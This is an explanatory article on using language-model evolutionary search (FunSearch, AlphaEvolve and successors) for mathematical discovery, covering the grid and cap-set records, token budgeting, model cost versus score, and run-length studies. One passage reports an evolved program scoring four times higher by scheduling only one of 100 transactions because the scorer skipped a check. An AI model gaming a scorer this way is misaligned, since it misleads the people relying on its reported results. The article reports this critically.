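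AlphaEvolve, a more powerful successor to FunSearch, can evolve whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolves one short function. In the mode used here, each program is a search method that has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best set found so far, instead of building a set directly. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

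Drawing on PatternBoost's sets, the users also told AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably nearly four-fold symmetric, that the two axes might not cross exactly at the centre of the grid, and that most of the points were probably near the edge. It found the 112-point set after a few days. On the 100 × 100 grid it raised the record from 160 to 164, which the team think can still be beaten. Charton and colleagues had guessed that the maximum there was about 176.

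The words "close to" and "might not" could matter because FunSearch's symmetric setup enforced exact symmetry about the centre, so it could not have found a slightly irregular or off-centre set. This may be one reason FunSearch fell behind on larger grids, although it also had far less computing time.

The 112-point set came partly from human insight. People noticed patterns in sets that computers had made, judged which patterns were likely to hold for the best sets, and put them into words that a language model could use. Ellenberg and colleagues had not noticed the tendency toward the edge until they saw such output, so in giving the advice they were partly passing one machine's results on to another.

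Georgiev and colleagues report no run without the advice on this problem, so its contribution is unknown. AlphaEvolve might have reached 112 anyway, given its stronger search. They did compare runs with and without advice on a different problem, which asks for a long list of +1s and −1s whose sums along certain evenly spaced terms stay small. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. With a hint to try lists with a multiplicative pattern, it reached 380 in the same time, though the longest possible list has 1,160 terms. They also found that experts in a problem always got much better results from the system than other users did. The advice therefore probably helped on the grid, though these findings don't show that it was necessary.

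A later result leaves the question open. Alfarano and Charton (2026) say that *Axplorer*, a faster version of PatternBoost, achieved the best known result at n = 64 with a fraction of the computing other methods used. They don't give the number of points, but the record by then was 112. Their method also starts from examples that a problem-specific program generates, and they don't say whether that program used symmetry.

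## Model choice, length of run and the authors' advice

Ellenberg and colleagues also meant their benchmark on the three problems to show how a mathematician should spend a small budget. In February 2025, they ran each of seven language models eight times on each problem. The 168 runs cost about $810, including $480 for GPT-4o. Based on the results, they advise mathematicians not to assume that a more expensive model will search better, and to make many short runs instead of a few long ones.

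### The unit of budget

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and usually charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Ellenberg and colleagues combine the two in one budget by converting input tokens to output tokens at their price ratio, and they call the total "relative tokens".

If a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token. A call with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens therefore uses 1,000/4 + 300 = 550 relative tokens. It costs the same as 550 output tokens, or $0.0022.

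The formula printed in the paper gives a different answer:

relative tokens = (output price / input price) × input tokens + output tokens

The same call uses 4 × 1,000 + 300 = 4,300 relative tokens by this formula. The price ratio appears to be inverted. In the project's documentation, kitft describes the relative cost of input tokens as typically less than one and uses 0.5 in an example.

The reported costs of the two most expensive models also fit the corrected ratio, under which a run of two million relative tokens costs as much as two million output tokens. At the time, output tokens cost $10 per million for GPT-4o and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gives exactly the reported $20 and $8. Under the printed formula, a GPT-4o run could cost $20 only if its prompts were empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash fits less well, because its output price was 40 cents per million and a run should have cost 80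 cents instead of the reported 50.

The error would affect anyone who copied the formula into the program's settings. With a limit of two million, the search could make about 3,600 calls like the one above using the correct ratio, but only about 465 using the printed one. The program's default ratio is 1, which counts input and output equally, so a user who wants the intended measure has to change it.

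Runs with the same budget in relative tokens can differ widely in price. One GPT-4o run cost $20, which would have paid for 40 runs with either of the two cheapest models, so if a cheap model and an expensive one tie in this benchmark, the cheap one is the better buy.

### Price and performance

The table gives each model's average over eight runs, where the score of a run is the best object it found.

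| Model | Cost per run | Cap sets | Tuples | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $20 | 388 | 510 | 89.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $8 | 382 | 561 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | $3 | 368 | 558 (impossible) | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.88 | 375 | 541 | 87.5 |
| Mistral Tiny | $0.80 | 387 | 558 | 88.5 |
| Codestral Mamba | $0.50 | 390 | 510 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.50 | 348 | 503 | 86.6 |

Ellenberg and colleagues found little correlation between price and performance. Their example is GPT-4o, which they call the best on the grid, middling on cap sets and one of the worst on tuples. "Middling" is too harsh, because its cap-set average of 388 was second only to Codestral Mamba's 390.

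Their general claim holds better for some problems than for others. For cap sets, the rank correlation between the models' prices and their average scores is about 0.1, where 1 means the two rankings agree and 0 means they are unrelated. For tuples it is at most about 0.5, allowing for the error in DeepSeek's average. For the grid it is about 0.8, so the more expensive models tended to do better, but the gain was tiny. The grid averages span less than three points, and Mistral Tiny came within a point of GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the price.

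Eight runs per model are also too few to rank the models reliably. One GPT-4o run on the grid reached 96, but the other seven averaged 88.3, and that average alone would have put GPT-4o behind three cheaper models. Codestral Mamba leads on cap sets because two of its runs reached 448. Its other six averaged about 371, lower than the averages of four other models.

The average is probably the wrong measure for a mathematician who will keep only the best object found. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average on all three problems, yet one of its runs produced the largest tuple in the benchmark, with 582 members. Ellenberg and colleagues recommend trying several models, and such erratic results are a good reason to do so.

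Mistral's two models did well for their price and were the only ones to reach 448 on cap sets. The company's gift of credits can't have biased the scoring, which is done by a fixed program. It could have affected the results indirectly if the team developed its prompts mainly with Mistral's models, but the paper doesn't say whether it did. kitft says another Mistral model, Codestral, is probably the best for the project's own use, but the benchmark did not include it.

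### Short runs against long runs

To test whether longer runs give better results, Ellenberg and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 million relative tokens in a single run, 50 times the usual amount. They did two such runs for each problem, restarting the weaker islands every 15 minutes in one, as in the short runs, and every hour in the other.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cost | Cap sets | Tuples | Grid |
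|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average short run | $0.50 | 348 | 503 | 86.6 |
| Best of eight short runs | $4 in all | 379 | 582 | 90 |
| Long run, 15-minute resets | $25 | 370 | 498 | 90 |
| Long run, one-hour resets | $25 | 349 | 561 | 86 |

Ellenberg and colleagues write that the best of the short runs was substantially better than a long run on all three problems. That is true of cap sets and tuples, but on the grid the long run with 15-minute resets tied the best short run at 90.

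The comparison still favors short runs, because the long runs used over six times as many tokens as the eight short runs together. A user could make 50 short runs for $25, and the best of the 50 would be at least as good as the best of the first eight.

This does not show that longer runs do harm. Even if the extra time had no effect, a short run would have the best score on a problem four times out of five, leaving ties aside, because eight of the ten runs were short. Four of the six long runs beat the average short run, so the extra tokens may have helped, though much less than fresh starts did. One long run per setting is not enough to conclude more.

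Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on its own earlier programs, which appear in every prompt. An early choice then shapes the rest of the run, and the only remedy is to start a new one. They think raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, might help, but it might also weaken the early stages of a run and produce more programs that don't work. The island resets could add to the problem because they copy successful programs from one island to another. After many resets, the programs on most islands may descend from the same few ancestors, though the paper tests neither this idea nor the effect of a higher temperature.

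Gideoni and Gal (2026) give a theoretical account of the same problem in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*. They define a discovery as an output that scores well and that the model was unlikely to produce. A search that keeps only the highest scores doesn't favor unlikely programs, so it tends to stay close to what the model writes readily. To correct this, they divide a program's selection weight by the probability that the model gave it. If two programs score the same, but the model had a 1 in 10 chance of writing one and a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the other, the search is 100 times as likely to keep the rarer one. They report that this method needs fewer samples than many existing ones on problems where solutions are rare. Their work makes the 2025 explanation more plausible, though they did not test it on FunSearch.

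### What later studies found about search budgets

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared short and long runs in a much larger test. They ran three newer evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, three from computer systems and two from geometry. Each run used GPT-5 mini and produced 200 proposed programs. Because the team logged every score, they could calculate the best result to expect from any number of runs stopped at any point.

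The best split between the number of runs and their length depended on the task, the system and the total budget. On a task about scheduling work for language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 programs and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. At the full budget, the best settings for the three systems tasks always used at least 32 of the 40 runs, but the best length ranged from 40 to 171 programs.

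The two studies also differed in what counted as a short run. A short FunSearch run could make several thousand calls to its model, while the longest runs in the later study made 200. The 2025 advice applies to runs that have already had plenty of time to improve, so it doesn't cover stopping FunSearch after a few dozen programs.

Comparisons between systems were just as sensitive to the number of runs. On a task about sending data between cloud data centres at low cost, EvoX ranked last of the three systems when judged on one run and first when judged on the best of 40. Oved and colleagues also found that extra runs expose mistakes in the scorer. AdaEvolve's best program for ordering database transactions scored more than four times any earlier result because it scheduled only one of the 100 transactions and the scorer didn't check for the missing ones. FunSearch users write their own evaluate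 functions, so they should investigate any sudden jump in the score before trusting it.

Evolution may not be needed at all. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. One method repeatedly samples programs from the model and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, adds a random selection of the programs that ran to the prompt, regardless of score, and generates another batch. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models.

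Plain repetition matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with random examples did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily shift by one or two. On one problem, which asks for a large set of vectors in 11 dimensions, none of the three methods came near the best known answer. They found 402 to 438 vectors, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget.

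The original FunSearch team got a different result: their search never completed its test task when the model saw only the starting program. Their 2023 model was far weaker, and the tasks also differ. In the newer study a program could run its own numerical search, while a priority function only ranks candidates. Ellenberg and colleagues report no runs without evolution, so it's unclear how close a user could get to their scores by asking the same model several thousand times.

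Changing the problem improved results far more than changing the search method. On one problem, a bound from mathematical analysis where lower is better, all three methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and with the same $20 budget all three reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. Changing the problem also helped on the isosceles grid, where requiring symmetry let a small Mistral model reach 96 points at n = 64, as many as GPT-4o's best run without that requirement. Expert hints helped too. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with its usual detailed prompt, but in only one of three with a bare description.

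### Whether the advice holds for newer models

None of the seven benchmarked models is close to the frontier now. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists results from this year that none of them could have approached. In August, for example, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, constructed Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, so a computer can check one quickly, just as it can check a cap set. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could find.

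The advice about price may stay useful for longer than the scores. In *LEVI*, Tanveer (2026) sends about 90% of requests, the small edits, to a small model and keeps a larger one for occasional attempts at a completely different approach. LEVI had the best score on six of seven problems from computer systems. It cost $4.50 on most of them, compared with $15 to $30 for earlier systems using frontier models. The comparison relies on those systems' published results, and none of the problems is mathematical, but it suggests that a search can rely on a cheap model for most of its work and still gain from using a strong one at the right moments.

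Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience in a later paper, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*. They used the open FunSearch on a new problem, mostly with a small Mistral model chosen because it was cheap, and their experiments cost about $10. They occasionally tried larger models and noticed no improvement, though they call this anecdotal. They point out that AlphaEvolve benefited from a more expensive model, so the finding may be particular to FunSearch, which uses the model to make small changes to short functions.

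### Which problems suit the method

In 2025 Ellenberg and colleagues judged FunSearch most useful in what they call "hard-soft" settings, where the evolved program can be imprecise because a rigorous program checks its output. They also considered it inexpensive and easy to adapt, but warned that its results depend heavily on how a problem is formulated.

Ellenberg has said that "we have no intuition yet" about which problems will be hard and which easy. The remark appeared in a press article excerpted in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can A.I. quicken the pace of math discovery?* At the time, he was part of a team applying for a grant from Exponentiating Mathematics, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

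The hypercube paper of January 2026 gives more specific advice. Besides the familiar conditions, that there are too many candidates to search through and that the score is quick to calculate, its authors suggest that a space only just too large to search completely may be easier than a vast one. They were looking for two orderings of n items with the largest possible "d-invariant", which roughly measures how complicated the network of orderings between them is. For n = 50 there are about 10^129 pairs of orderings, compared with about 10^1233 subsets of a 64 × 64 grid.

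The problem was also natural but, unlike cap sets, little studied. The team already had a construction with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n. Within half an hour, FunSearch found a program for n = 11 that reached 17, matching this construction. The program did badly at n = 13, but a new search that started from it soon reached 21, again matching the construction, by changing one number in the code. The team compared the two programs, tried other values for that number by hand, and got a rule that gave 2n − 5 for every n.

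This success does not quite fit the "hard-soft" description, because the evolved program had to output the two orderings itself, with no solve function to repair mistakes. Ellenberg and colleagues also treat it as an exception, since programs evolved on one size usually do poorly on others. Their example of poor performance is the function evolved on the 9 × 9 grid, which the 2025 paper had presented as a case of generalisation. Both descriptions fit, because the function beat random priorities on larger grids but fell well short of the best possible sets.

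AlphaEvolve made the real advance, but only after a long run. After several hours its programs had improved only slightly on the known construction, but the team left it running overnight, in October 2025 according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By morning it had found a construction whose d-invariant grows faster than any constant multiple of n. When n is a power of 2, the d-invariant is (n/2) log₂ n, which is 80 for n = 32, compared with 60 for the old construction. The team proved that the pattern continues and that the orderings between the two form a high-dimensional cube. In the April 2026 article, Ellenberg stressed that the team had asked for something else and had not expected a cube.

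A policy of short runs would have ended this one too early, but the lengths of AlphaEvolve and FunSearch runs are hard to compare. AlphaEvolve tested only 3,000 to 5,000 programs that night, perhaps no more than a short FunSearch run would. But it used stronger models, at a cost of about $70, and its prompt contained hints and asked for a general construction. Nobody has reported what several shorter AlphaEvolve runs would have found for the same money.

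The logs also contained earlier programs that produced the right orderings when n was a power of 2 but did badly at other sizes. The score added up the results for every n from 10 to 50, so those programs died out. The largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, and Ellenberg and colleagues realised afterwards that they could have credited each program at size n with its best result at any size up to n. That score would have rewarded the early programs. AlphaEvolve later found the same orderings again, in a program that also worked tolerably at the other sizes.
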